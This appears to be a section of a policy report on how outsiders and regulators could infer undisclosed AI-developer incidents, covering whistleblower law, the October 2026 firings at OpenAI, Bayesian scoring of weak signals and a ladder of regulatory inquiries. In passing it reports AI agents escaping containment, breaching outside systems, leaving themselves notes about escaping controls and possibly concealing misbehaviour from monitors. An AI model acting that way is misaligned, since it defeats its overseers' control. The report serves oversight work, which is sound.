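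Developers still use ordinary confidentiality agreements, and they have good reasons for some of them. A detailed account of an incident could reveal trade secrets or help attackers exploit an unfixed weakness. But the same agreement can deter an employee who only wants to say that the incident happened.

Share-based pay discourages leaks even without a contract. An employee whose savings are mostly in company shares loses money if a leak lowers their value, and so do colleagues and friends. This matters most just before a share listing, when a scandal is most expensive for the company. Staff at a private developer may also be unable to sell their shares until the company arranges a sale.

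Employees may also doubt that they could prove retaliation. Sayidali and colleagues, who campaign for stronger protections, cite a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about child safety. OpenAI said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders can't tell which account is true, and colleagues considering a complaint may not know either.

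Developers can give employees safer ways to raise concerns internally. By June 2024 OpenAI had an anonymous "integrity hotline", according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). A hotline helps only if employees trust the people who run it. Former OpenAI employee William Saunders (2024) told the US Senate that insiders need legal protection and a clear point of contact. Senators also asked OpenAI whether it followed the rules against retaliation that it imposes on its suppliers. After the Hugging Face breach, a coalition of state attorneys general called on OpenAI to protect employees from retaliation, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

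### What the law protects

No general federal law protects private-sector whistleblowers in the United States. Most protections cover only reports of particular kinds of lawbreaking, and many internal AI incidents break no law.

| Measure | Status | Whom it protects | What they can report | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | In force since January 2026 | Employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | The state attorney general, federal authorities, or people in the company with power to act |
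| EU whistleblower directive | Extended to the AI Act in August 2026 | People who learned of a breach through their work | Breaches of the AI Act | The employer or the authorities, including the AI Office |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (US) | Bill introduced in May 2025 | AI employees | Substantial and specific dangers to public health, public safety or national security, as well as breaches of the law | The employer or the government |

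SB 53 protects fewer people than its supporters had hoped. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies for whistleblower protection. An engineer who sees a model escape may not qualify, because assessing such risks isn't part of the job. The reported harm must also be potentially enormous, unless the developer has broken SB 53 itself. The law does require large developers to set up an anonymous internal reporting channel and give employees monthly updates on their reports.

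The EU's AI Office opened a channel in November 2025 for reporting breaches anonymously in any official EU language. Protection from retaliation followed in August 2026, after most of that year's known incidents had happened. It is unclear how far this protection would help an employee in San Francisco whose contract is with a US company.

The federal bill would cover dangers that are not yet illegal, which Sayidali and colleagues consider its most important feature. In June 2026 two senators proposed a nearly identical text as an amendment to the annual defence bill that would also protect contractors. A separate draft, the Great American AI Act, has its own whistleblower rules. But *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that efforts to pass binding AI safeguards stalled in Congress that month. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*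 (Stan, 2026) describes another draft that would override state AI laws. Depending on its final wording, that draft could weaken SB 53's protections.

These measures mainly protect people who go to their employer or the authorities. SB 53 does not protect employees who go to a newspaper, and the EU directive protects them only under certain conditions, such as when the authorities have failed to act or the danger is imminent. Better legal protection could therefore mean that regulators learn more but the public sees fewer leaks, because employees would have a safer place to take the same information.

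### The October 2026 dismissals

Around 1 October 2026, OpenAI fired three members of its safety staff: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, a programme manager. Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face breach, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, whose researchers had examined the breach from outside.

OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. It told Forlini (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026) that it had found a pattern of misconduct with a number of violations. It did not disclose what the violations were or link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face breach. In its public statement, quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said the firings "were not about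 safety concerns or speaking out" and that its work required a high degree of trust.

The three reported being given different reasons. Korbak said OpenAI had told him, only verbally, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni said he was told he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. The researchers wrote in a joint letter that he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Wang said the stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She said OpenAI had given her this access for recruiting and had not removed it when she asked. Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, adds that she said she had opened an email by accident and reported it within minutes.

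The three also denied leaking to *The Information* concerns about OpenAI's ability to monitor its Astra model. The publication had run an article on the subject on 1 September. Korbak had also discussed the model publicly, and Blumenthal cited one of his posts in the September letter. There is no evidence that the post contributed to his dismissal.

Both accounts leave out things that outsiders would need to know. OpenAI may have good reasons not to publish details of a personnel investigation, and a company can legitimately dismiss people who mishandle confidential material, but outsiders can't check its general description. The researchers' accounts are more specific, though each researcher has an obvious interest in how the story looks, and nobody outside has seen the full evidence. Koch isn't neutral either, since he helps AI whistleblowers.

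In their letter of 8 October, the researchers wrote that the way OpenAI had carried out and explained the dismissals was making colleagues "afraid to speak". They worried that OpenAI would use the case to end its work with METR or give outside evaluators less access. Wang warned that employees who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups could be dismissed next. Nobody has published a survey of OpenAI's staff, so the extent of this fear is unknown. But colleagues could become more careful without knowing who is right, because OpenAI dismissed three people over how they handled information and did not publicly explain what was allowed.

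SB 53 might not have helped the three researchers even if their account is entirely correct. The law does not name outside evaluators such as METR as recipients of reports, and the researchers have not publicly described their conversations as reports of a catastrophic risk.

If the dismissals frightened OpenAI's staff, leaks will become rarer even if incidents do not. Silence from employees after October 2026 would then be even weaker evidence than before that no incident had occurred.

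## Combining weak signals into a probability

Suppose a developer postpones a model, loses two safety leads, rewrites its safety framework and advertises for security staff, all within one quarter. Each event alone is weak evidence of an undisclosed incident. The odds rule lets an outsider combine them by multiplying the prior odds by each signal's likelihood ratio. This only works if the signals are independent, which they often aren't.

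### A worked example

The inputs in this example are illustrative. The outsider starts with a 5% chance that the developer has an undisclosed incident, or odds of 1 to 19. The likelihood ratios are 1.5 for the delay, 1.5 for the departures, 1.3 for the framework change and 1.2 for the hiring. Most of these are lower than the ratios in earlier examples because ordinary causes could explain nearly every such signal in 2026.

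The product of the four ratios is 3.51, which raises the odds to 3.51 to 19, a probability of about 16%. Then an employee gives a reporter a detailed account of a test that went wrong. A ratio of 8 for the leak raises the odds to 28 to 19, or about 60%.

| Latest evidence | Likelihood ratio | Probability if the signals are independent | Probability if one cause explains the first four |
|---|---|---|---|
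| None yet | – | 5% | 5% |
| Delay | 1.5 | 7% | 7% |
| Departures | 1.5 | 11% | 7% |
| Framework change | 1.3 | 13% | 7% |
| Security hiring | 1.2 | 16% | 7% |
| Detailed leak | 8 | 60% | 39% |

The leak alone would raise the probability from 5% to about 30%, nearly twice as high as the other four signals together would raise it.

### When signals share a cause

The last column of the table assumes that something other than an incident, such as a share listing, caused all of the first four signals. *AI #192* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic filed for its listing in late October 2026. A company in that position might delay a risky launch, ask its lawyers to reword its policies, hire security staff to reassure investors, and lose employees who can soon sell their shares. An outsider who sees one of these changes should expect the others, so together they count for little more than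 one signal. With a combined ratio of 1.5, the four raise the probability only to about 7%, and the leak then raises it to 39%.

Suppose 50 of 1,000 quarters contain an undisclosed incident. All four signals appear together in 15 of those 50 quarters and, because of listings and similar upheavals, in 190 of the other 950. Of the 205 quarters in which an outsider would see all four signals, 15 (7%) would contain an incident.

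If the four signals were independent and each appeared in a fifth of the quarters without an incident, all four would appear together in only about 2 of every 1,000 such quarters. An outsider who keeps seeing them together should therefore suspect a common cause and stop multiplying their probabilities as if they were independent.

That common cause could also be an incident. Suppose a serious incident leads to all four changes in 3% of incident quarters, while in other quarters they coincide only by chance, 0.16% of the time. The combined ratio is then about 19, and the probability rises to 50% instead of 16%. Multiplying the separate ratios can therefore underestimate the probability as well as overestimate it. But the 50% figure holds only if the innocent causes are independent, which is unlikely because AI developers reorganise and raise money so often.

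A leak can also overlap with the other signals. If a safety lead resigns and then talks to a reporter, the departure and the leak both come from one person's view of events.

### Errors in choosing the evidence

Outsiders who choose the time window after learning of an incident can almost always find a signal. If each of the four organisational signals appears in a fifth of quarters for ordinary reasons, at least one will appear in 59% of quarters. The chance of finding at least one in the previous year is 97%.

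A wide window also weakens each signal. Suppose delays occur in 30% of quarters with an incident and 20% of quarters without one, a ratio of 1.5. If the outsider counts a delay in any of the past four quarters, the ratio falls to about 1.1, because the three extra quarters mostly add false alarms. Writing down the signals and the window in advance avoids this.

People also tend to remember the times a signal seemed right. Astra's delay and Fable's withdrawal would both count, although a hidden incident probably caused neither. If half of all quarters contain an undisclosed incident, even a worthless signal will seem right half the time.

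The calculation should also account for signals that are absent. In the worked example, the delay and the departures raise the probability to 11%. If the developer then doesn't change its framework or hire extra security staff, the probability should fall to about 9%, assuming that framework changes and extra security hiring each occur in a fifth of quarters without an incident.

Uneven press coverage is another source of error. *The Lab Vibepocalypse*, a newsletter article from August 2026, relays a rumour from an anonymous X account that a particular person had left OpenAI, although the writer did not know who that person was. Few companies get this much attention. An outsider who relies on the news will count more signals at OpenAI even if its staff leave no more often than anyone else's. A better method is to fix a list of developers in advance and compare each with its own past.

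### Listing rival explanations

Before calculating a probability, an outsider should list the possible causes of what they have seen and ask what else each cause would produce. Google in August 2026 is a good practice case. The company had probably known about its Gemini breaches for about two weeks when Demis Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind. Jeff Dean and Sanjay Ghemawat, two of Google's best-known engineers, had already left.

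| Explanation | What else it would produce | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The undisclosed breaches | Exits among security and testing staff; new limits on tests | Leavers with no role in testing |
| A new company | Colleagues leaving together for the same employer | Leavers with no new job |
| A shift away from research | Researchers leaving; research teams shrinking or merging | Exits spread evenly across the company |

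*The Lab Vibepocalypse* reports that Dean and Ghemawat had started a company together, which is enough to explain their exits. It also mentions speculation that Google was moving away from research. Another prominent researcher, Noam Shazeer, had left in June, probably before Google heard about the breaches, so people already had other reasons to go. The writer warned that guessing a company's internal state from outside is always difficult.

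One observation that is much more likely under one explanation than the others can be more informative than several that fit all of them. Suppose the people leaving a developer are mostly security staff, and that this happens in 60% of cases with an incident and 15% of cases without one. The likelihood ratio is 4, which is higher than the combined ratio for the four weak signals even if they are independent. This observation would raise the probability of an incident from 7% to about 24%.

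A visible change sometimes doesn't show why a developer made it. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes an exchange between Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and a critic, Nathan Calvin. Calvin complained, among other things, that the company had dropped its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop. Amodei replied that it had needed the flexibility. Neither explanation involves an incident, and because both men agree on what changed, rereading the two versions of the policy would not show who is right. It would help more to see what Anthropic does when it can't meet one of its own safety requirements.

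### What the starting figure should be

The 5% in the worked example is an assumption, and it is hard to replace with a measured figure. Company filings look like a natural source. In *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, Chincholikar and Chawla (2026) took 307 incidents at 21 US-listed companies from the AI Incident Database, which draws on media reports, and searched the reports each company filed with the SEC in the 12 months after each incident.

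The filings specifically identified only 4 of the 307 incidents (1.3%) and mentioned 3 more through a lawsuit or another legal consequence. For 278, the company offered only general language about AI risks, which matched both the technology and the kind of harm in just 84 cases. The incidents that appeared tended to involve legal proceedings or large losses, such as about $304 million at Zillow and $478 million at Cruise, General Motors' driverless-car business.

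Chincholikar and Chawla stress that the companies may have had no legal duty to report the other incidents. They also note that a database built from media reports misses internal failures that got no publicity. The study therefore can't be used to estimate how often developers hide incidents. It also leaves out private companies, which at the time included OpenAI and Anthropic, and more than half of its incidents involved Alphabet or Meta.

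The study shows that a filing that mentions no incidents is very weak evidence that none occurred. If companies specifically report 1.3% of their incidents, such a filing should lower a 5% estimate of the probability of an incident only to about 4.9%.

A larger study, *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026), found a similar pattern when it compared 1,901 incidents with the filings of the companies that provided or used the AI systems. The companies reported fewer than 2% of the incidents, and half of the incidents belonged to a type of risk that the company had never disclosed. Filings covered the relevant type of risk more often for system failures (67%), a group that includes security weaknesses. But a company can warn about hacking every year whether or not anyone has hacked it. Companies revised their warnings to reflect the specific incident in only 1% of cases,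 so changes to this text would rarely have revealed an incident.

#### Counting from the 2026 cases

The known cases of 2026 give a rough base rate. Four developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta) over the first three quarters of the year make 12 developer-quarters. In 5 of these, the developer appears to have known about an unpublished incident for more than a week, or in 6 if Meta also kept quiet that long. Including incidents the developer hadn't noticed raises the count to 10.

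These figures overstate the base rate, since the four companies are on the list because their incidents came to light. A fairer count would use all twelve companies known to have published safety frameworks. If the other eight had no undisclosed incidents, the share falls to between 14% and 17% for incidents the developer knew about, and to 28% for all incidents. The other eight may have had some, so these are minimum figures for the group.

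So 5% is probably too low for a leading developer in 2026, though it could be reasonable for a rarer event, such as the theft of a model's weights. If every minor failure counts, the probability at a large developer is close to 100% and the question is no longer useful. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by Mowshowitz, lists internal failures covered in Anthropic's own August report, including agents that ran unmonitored with access to sensitive resources. Before choosing a starting figure, an outsider therefore has to decide how serious an incident must be to count.

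Developers can withhold relevant evidence, which is another reason to start from a higher probability. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the internal version of that report for the evaluator METR. They agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, but examples left out of the public version made them think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

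Withheld evidence isn't always worse than what is published, though. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping its competitors, and METR thought much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. The two reviews give outsiders a reason to distrust a reassuring public record, but they don't provide a number for correcting it.

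The count also depends on how easily developers can find their own incidents. Rein (2026) notes in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* that current models still seem bad at hiding what they do, and that the recent incidents left plenty of evidence in logs and in the models' written reasoning. In one case at OpenAI, a monitoring system flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes. If future models learn to conceal their actions, developers could find fewer incidents even as more happen.

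#### Starting at 50%

A starting probability of 50% is defensible for the largest developers, given the count of 5 or 6 quarters in 12. At that starting point, the signals are much less useful for choosing whom to question.

Suppose one of four developers shows all four organisational signals and the other three show none. Assume again that the signals are independent and that each appears in a fifth of the quarters that have no incident.

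| Starting probability | Developer with all four signals | Each developer with none | Expected incidents at the other three combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 16% | 3% | 0.10 |
| 50% | 78% | 40% | 1.2 |

If the prior probability of an incident is 5%, the developer with the signals is more likely to have had one than the other three combined, so it makes sense to question that developer first. If the prior is 50%, questioning only that developer would find 0.78 incidents on average and miss 1.2 at the others. If the signals share a cause and have a combined likelihood ratio of 1.5, the gap at the 50% prior narrows to about 60% for that developer and 47% for each of the others. It is then better to question all four, unless that would take a lot of resources.

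### Scoring the signals against the 2026 cases

The table below covers six incidents whose dates are clear enough to compare. "Before" means the signal appeared while the developer was probably keeping the incident quiet, whether or not the incident caused the signal. "Only after" includes signals that appeared on the day of disclosure.

| Incident | Delay, pause or withdrawal | Framework change | Departures | Security hiring | Leak |
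|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor access (Anthropic) | Before | Before | Unknown | Before | Not seen |
| German wiki (OpenAI) | Before | Before | Before | Unknown | Only after |
| Hugging Face breach (OpenAI) | Only after | Only after | Only after | Unknown | Not seen |
| Three breaches in Irregular's tests (Anthropic) | Only after | Not seen | Unknown | Unknown | Not seen |
| Breaches in Irregular's tests (Google) | Not seen | Unknown | Before | Unknown | Unknown |
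| January breach (Anthropic) | Before | Not seen | Unknown | Unknown | Not seen |

Eight of the 30 cells read "before", but each of those eight signals had another plausible cause, such as the government order against Fable or the merger of OpenAI's safety and research teams. No public evidence shows that an undisclosed incident caused any of them.

The table also uses some events twice. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing a stage of training after the wave of incidents. By then, Anthropic had disclosed three breaches but not the one from January, so its slowdown counts as "only after" in one row and "before" in another. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) presented the company's changes as a response to the incidents already public, so the "before" is probably a coincidence. OpenAI's slowdown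 of Astra appears in the rows for both the wiki and the Hugging Face breach.

For the same reason, the table leaves out the June incidents that OpenAI disclosed in October. Their rows would mostly repeat the OpenAI signals of July and August and make the record look larger than it is. But leaving them out hides the best result for leaks, the remark an OpenAI employee made to *Time*. The table also omits the attack on RubyGems, because outsiders don't know when OpenAI learned of it.

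These cases are far too few to measure a likelihood ratio. Suppose a signal had appeared in 3 of 6 periods with an undisclosed incident and in 4 of 20 periods without one. The estimated ratio would be 2.5, but the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.8 to 8, so the signal could be useless or as strong as the leak in the worked example. The true uncertainty is greater because the six cases come from only three developers, at least two of which share a testing vendor.

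Nobody can reliably compile the 20 periods without an incident either. Anthropic's January breach, for example, would have put several quarters in the wrong group until August. Such mistakes usually make a signal look weaker than it is, because they count some incident quarters as clean.

Even a much larger sample can contain too few of the cases that matter. Chincholikar and Chawla had 307 incidents, but companies substantively disclosed only 7 of them in the filings. Their test of whether companies disclosed severe incidents more often than limited ones had only a 23% chance of detecting even a threefold difference.

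Researchers would need about 290 quarters with an incident and 290 without for a conventional test to distinguish a signal that appears in 30% of incident quarters from one that appears in 20% of quarters whether or not an incident occurred. Twelve developers produce 48 quarters of data a year. Even if half of those quarters contained an undisclosed incident and researchers eventually learned which, collecting enough data would take about 12 years. The ratios would probably change during that time as developers changed how they monitor their models and respond to incidents.

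## How regulators could use signals to open an inquiry

An outsider who puts the probability of an undisclosed incident at 16% can do little except keep watching, but a regulator can ask the developer. The regulator only has to estimate the probability well enough to decide whether asking is worth the trouble, which is much easier than determining whether an incident happened.

### Who may ask, and on what grounds

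Most bodies that can demand answers from a developer don't have to suspect anything first. In *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), the US Supreme Court held that an agency may investigate "just because it wants assurance" that nobody is breaking the law. The inquiry has to fall within the agency's authority, and the demand has to be reasonably specific and relevant. The usual obstacle is therefore the scope of that authority, because an internal incident may not break any law the agency enforces.

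| Body | What it can demand | What it needs first | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Documents and information; access to a model to evaluate it | For information, a need for it to assess compliance. For an evaluation, insufficient answers or a systemic risk to investigate | Since 2 August 2026 |
| California's Office of Emergency Services | Nothing, but it receives reports | – | Since January 2026 |
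| California attorney general | Documents and answers, by subpoena | A possible breach of a law the office enforces | Long-standing |
| New York, under the RAISE Act | Incident reports within 72 hours; the attorney general can sue | For a lawsuit, a missed report or a false statement | From January 2027 |
| US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Documents and answers; special reports on an industry | For a demand, reason to believe the company has evidence about an unfair or deceptive practice. For a special report, no suspicion at all | Long-standing |
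| Super Intelligence Force (the White House task force) | Nothing | – | Since October 2026 |

The AI Office has the widest powers. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, it can ask a developer for any information it needs to assess compliance, provided it states its purpose and sets a deadline. Developers that refuse or mislead it can face fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover, according to *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026).

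Article 92 lets the Office run its own evaluation of a model, through a software connection or the model's source code. This power is aimed at models rather than events. An evaluation could show that a model tends to break out of test environments, but the proof that it did so in May would be in the developer's logs. The Office is still working out its methods. The European Commission's *Call for participants* asks experts for input on "embedded evaluations", which presumably means testing models inside the companies that build them.

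A panel of independent scientists can also send the Office a formal alert, but only if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. A late release and two resignations could not support an alert because they don't identify a model or a risk. The panel has had little time to develop a practice for issuing alerts. It first met in person on 23 November 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

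California's Office of Emergency Services must accept incident reports from the public as well as developers. SB 53 requires the reporting form to cover the date of the incident, why it qualifies as a critical safety incident, a short description and whether it involved internal use of a model. Someone who has noticed only indirect signals can't provide any of this information. The Office must review developers' reports but may ignore the public's, and SB 53 gives it no power to question a company. It can pass a report to other agencies, and the attorney general can then issue subpoenas under general investigative powers.

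New York's RAISE Act also creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The attorney general will be able to seek up to $1 million in penalties for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

The FTC has the best American tool for putting the same questions to every developer. Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets it order companies to file special reports even if it suspects none of them of wrongdoing, and in September 2025 it used this power to question seven companies about companion chatbots. But the Paperwork Reduction Act requires White House approval before an agency puts the same questions to ten or more companies. Twelve developers are known to have published safety frameworks, so the FTC would have to get that approval or leave some of them out.

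The federal process that began in October 2026 is voluntary. Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which gives it until mid-February 2027 to settle how the government should handle the technology. The task force did not discuss any new laws or rules at its first meeting. Its leaders had warned companies that "delayed notification" would not be tolerated, without saying how they would respond to it. On 3 December they agreed with company leaders on deadlines for four goals of a non-binding accord, including hiring outside safety auditors by the end of the month, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026).

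On 16 October, three federal agencies published guidance that, according to Hoefer, defines a control incident as one in which an AI agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's controls, whether or not anyone outside the company is affected. The guidance also defines near misses. The definition of a control incident may be the most useful federal contribution so far. It comes much closer to describing an internal incident than anything in SB 53, but developers can ignore the guidance.

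### What officials did in 2026

| Date | Who acted | Step | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 3 August | 15 state attorneys general | Told OpenAI to preserve evidence | The Hugging Face breach |
| After 21 July | Representatives Pat Ryan and Greg Casar | Asked OpenAI about similar cases | The Hugging Face breach |
| 24 August | Alabama attorney general | Subpoena to OpenAI | The same breach and press reports about it |
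| 24 August | EU AI Office | First information requests to developers | New powers, and a summer of public incidents |
| 7 September | European Commission | Confirmed it was examining the wiki case | OpenAI's report |
| 9 September | Senator Richard Blumenthal | Seven questions to OpenAI | The wiki findings, press reports and an employee's remark |
| By 14 October | EU AI Office | Investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic | Both companies' disclosed breaches |
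| 16 November | California attorney general | Lawsuit against OpenAI | The breaches, and incomplete answers to subpoenas |

All of these steps followed an incident that was already public, and none relied on indirect signals alone. States had also sent OpenAI a subpoena in June, before the Hugging Face breach, but *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (Condon, 2026) reports that the subpoena concerned the safety of people using the company's chatbot.

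Blumenthal came closest to using an outside signal to open an inquiry. Starting from the OpenAI employee's vague remark to *Time*, he wrote a letter asking for a list, by 24 September, of every case in which OpenAI's agents had escaped containment. But two major incidents were already public by then, so he would probably have written even without the remark.

#### The wording of a question

*GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records* (Mack, 2026) dates the states' letter to 13 days after OpenAI admitted its part in the breach. *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack* (Stan, 2026) reports that the attorneys general wanted all records of the breach, including notes an agent had left itself about escaping its controls. Alabama's attorney general followed with a subpoena three weeks after the letter, which his office announced on 24 August.

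The Alabama Attorney General's *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026) shows how a formal demand can come close to covering an incident that the regulator has never heard of. It came 11 days before the public learned that agents had filled the German wiki with junk, which OpenAI probably already knew. The subpoena demanded all documents on any other incident in which an OpenAI model had made "unauthorized intrusions into" a computer, network or electronic service, or had gained unauthorised access to one. Because anyone could edit the wiki, OpenAI could have argued that the agents had not intruded. A question based on the federal definition would have been harder to avoid, because that definition depends on whether the agents defied OpenAI's own limits.

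Nolan reports that Ryan and Casar, both members of Congress, asked whether OpenAI knew of any similar cases, and that Ryan said the company had refused to answer. Individual members can't force a company to reply. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, asked whether OpenAI had stonewalled Congress while answering the EU, which can compel answers.

#### What the answers were worth

Regulators in Brussels first sent a formal questionnaire, then looked more closely at particular companies. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* explains that the August requests were titled "Simple request for information" and that developers of the most powerful models received extra questions. The questions covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

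By mid-October the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, Euronews first reported in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). It isn't clear whether these requests were part of the August batch. One topic was whether models run in environments they can't break out of.

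The Commission also received reports that were not clearly required. A spokesman said in The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026) that it was examining the one on the wiki and was in close contact with OpenAI. Hennis points out that a dormant website full of chatter hardly fits the Act's definition of a serious incident, and that the code of practice makes reporting easier by stating that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. But the Commission confirmed in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* that OpenAI did not formally report the RubyGems attack. The AI Office knew about the attack and was in touch with the company, but a regulator that waited for reports would have missed it.

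California learned more from OpenAI than the public did, including the admission of more than 80 losses of control, but less than it wanted. According to the California Attorney General, OpenAI otherwise answered his subpoenas with blog posts, public information and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. Johnson (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* that the Attorney General sued in November, accusing the company of obstruction among other things. These are one side's allegations in a lawsuit. The complaint's heading cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53.

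Regulators can sometimes get an answer without legally compelling one. According to Fischer and Presta, Google disclosed its Gemini breaches only when the *Wall Street Journal* asked it for a comment. The newspaper evidently had something specific to ask about, and a company that gets a specific question has to assume that the person asking already knows part of the answer. Regulators therefore have good reason to mention what they have noticed.

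### A ladder of steps

A regulator could arrange its options from cheap to expensive and move up only as the evidence grows.

#### A standard question to every developer

Once a quarter, the regulator would ask every frontier developer whether it knew of any control incident, security breach or failed safeguard in the previous three months. The question could be routine because nobody would be under suspicion.

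The form should also ask which records the developer searched, how it searched them, and which it left out. Otherwise a developer that has not looked can truthfully answer "none known". Anthropic would have given that answer about its tests in early July 2026, before it first searched its records. Of these steps, only this question directly helps with incidents the developer hasn't noticed.

#### A targeted information request

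If a developer's behaviour looked odd, the regulator would send it a request that named the signals and their dates. For example, the regulator might ask whether any internal incident had contributed to a two-month release delay or to the departure of two safety leads in the same period.

A regulator would also have to ask about incidents separately from the signals. A developer that had delayed a model because of a chip shortage could explain the delay truthfully and completely without mentioning an unrelated breach. This was probably normal in 2026. Astra's delay had a good public explanation while OpenAI was hiding the wiki.

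#### A preservation order

A preservation order requires a company to keep its records but not yet to hand them over. The important records would be activity logs, models' written reasoning, security alerts and staff messages. The Alabama subpoena contains a good template. It required OpenAI to report any loss of relevant documents immediately and, for any that no longer existed, to say who had destroyed them, when and why.

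The order to preserve records has to go out no later than the targeted request, because the request reveals which records matter. Companies also routinely delete old logs, even without bad faith. Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher quoted by Nolan, compared the outside investigation of the Hugging Face breach to a plane-crash inquiry in which the wreckage was already gone. He was mainly criticizing OpenAI's restrictions on the investigators, but deleted logs would also deprive investigators of evidence.

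Keeping all data is expensive. Anthropic's wider search in August covered about 481 million transcripts. Some developers' logs also contain private conversations that the developers would otherwise have to delete. GovAI recommends that lawmakers specify in advance which data developers must preserve, which would make many individual orders unnecessary.

#### An inspection

In an inspection, the regulator's own experts would read logs and interview staff at the company. No American body in the table has clear power to do this routinely at a frontier developer. An attorney general who sues can obtain documents and testimony through the court, but only after months of argument. The EU's model evaluations are the nearest equivalent to an inspection. OpenAI invited the investigators who spent six days there in 2026, and it set the terms.

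### When a step is worth its cost

A step is justified when the harm it can be expected to avert is larger than its cost. If *p* is the probability of an undisclosed incident, *B* the harm that the step would avert if there is one, and *C* the cost to both the regulator and the developer, then the regulator should act when:

p × B > C, or p > C ÷ B

The costs and harms below are invented units, so only their ratios matter.

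| Step | Cost | Harm averted if there is an incident | Probability needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard question | 0.2 | 20 | 1% |
| Targeted request | 1 | 20 | 5% |
| Preservation order | 0.5 | 5 | 10% |
| Inspection | 10 | 20 | 50% |

The preservation order prevents less harm because it reveals nothing by itself. It helps only when the records would otherwise have disappeared, which we assume happens in a quarter of cases.

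In the earlier worked example, four organisational signals raised the probability of a hidden incident from 5% to 7% if they shared a cause, which is just enough for a targeted request under this table. If the signals were independent, the probability rose to 16%, which is also enough for a preservation order. Adding a detailed leak raised it to 39% with a shared cause or 60% with independent signals, and only the higher figure would justify an inspection.

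These thresholds assume that each step always works. If a developer's answer revealed the incident only half the time, a request would avert 10 units on average and would need a probability of 10%. The organisational signals with a shared cause would then no longer be enough to justify a request.

A regulator may not need signals to open an inquiry. Among the twelve developers with published frameworks, at least 14% to 17% of quarters in 2026 contained an incident that the developer knew about and kept quiet. That rate is high enough to justify asking all twelve, even if asking works only half the time. Signals matter more afterward, when the regulator has to decide whose answer to check and what to ask about.

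#### Learning from the answer

The main advantage of a ladder is that each answer gives the regulator new evidence. Suppose a regulator sends a targeted request in each of 100 situations like the one at 39%, so that 39 of them involve an undisclosed incident.

| Answer | With an incident | Without one | Probability of an incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admits the incident | 15 | 0 | 100% |
| Incomplete or evasive | 16 | 9 | 64% |
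| Convincing denial | 8 | 52 | 13% |

The 25 companies that gave evasive answers are now above the 50% threshold, so the regulator inspects them. If an inspection always finds the incident, the 100 requests and 25 inspections uncover 31 incidents. This averts 620 units of harm and costs 350, a net gain of 270. Inspecting all 100 companies would uncover all 39 incidents and avert 780 units of harm, but it would cost 1,000, a net loss of 220. Sending the requests without inspecting any company would give a net gain of 200.

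The ladder misses eight incidents, about a fifth of the total, because the developers denied them convincingly. Some of those developers lied, and others didn't know about the incidents. A fine for false answers would reduce the number who lie but not the number who don't know.

The harm averted is by far the least certain input. For a website full of junk posts, it might be close to zero, and no formal step would be worthwhile. If somebody had stolen a model's weights, it might be 200 units instead of 20, and a 5% probability would justify an inspection. The harm also includes other companies' lost chance to learn from the incident. All four developers that used Irregular's tests were exposed to the same fault, so any one of them could have warned the other three by answering early.

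### How other regulators use unofficial information

#### Outbreak rumours

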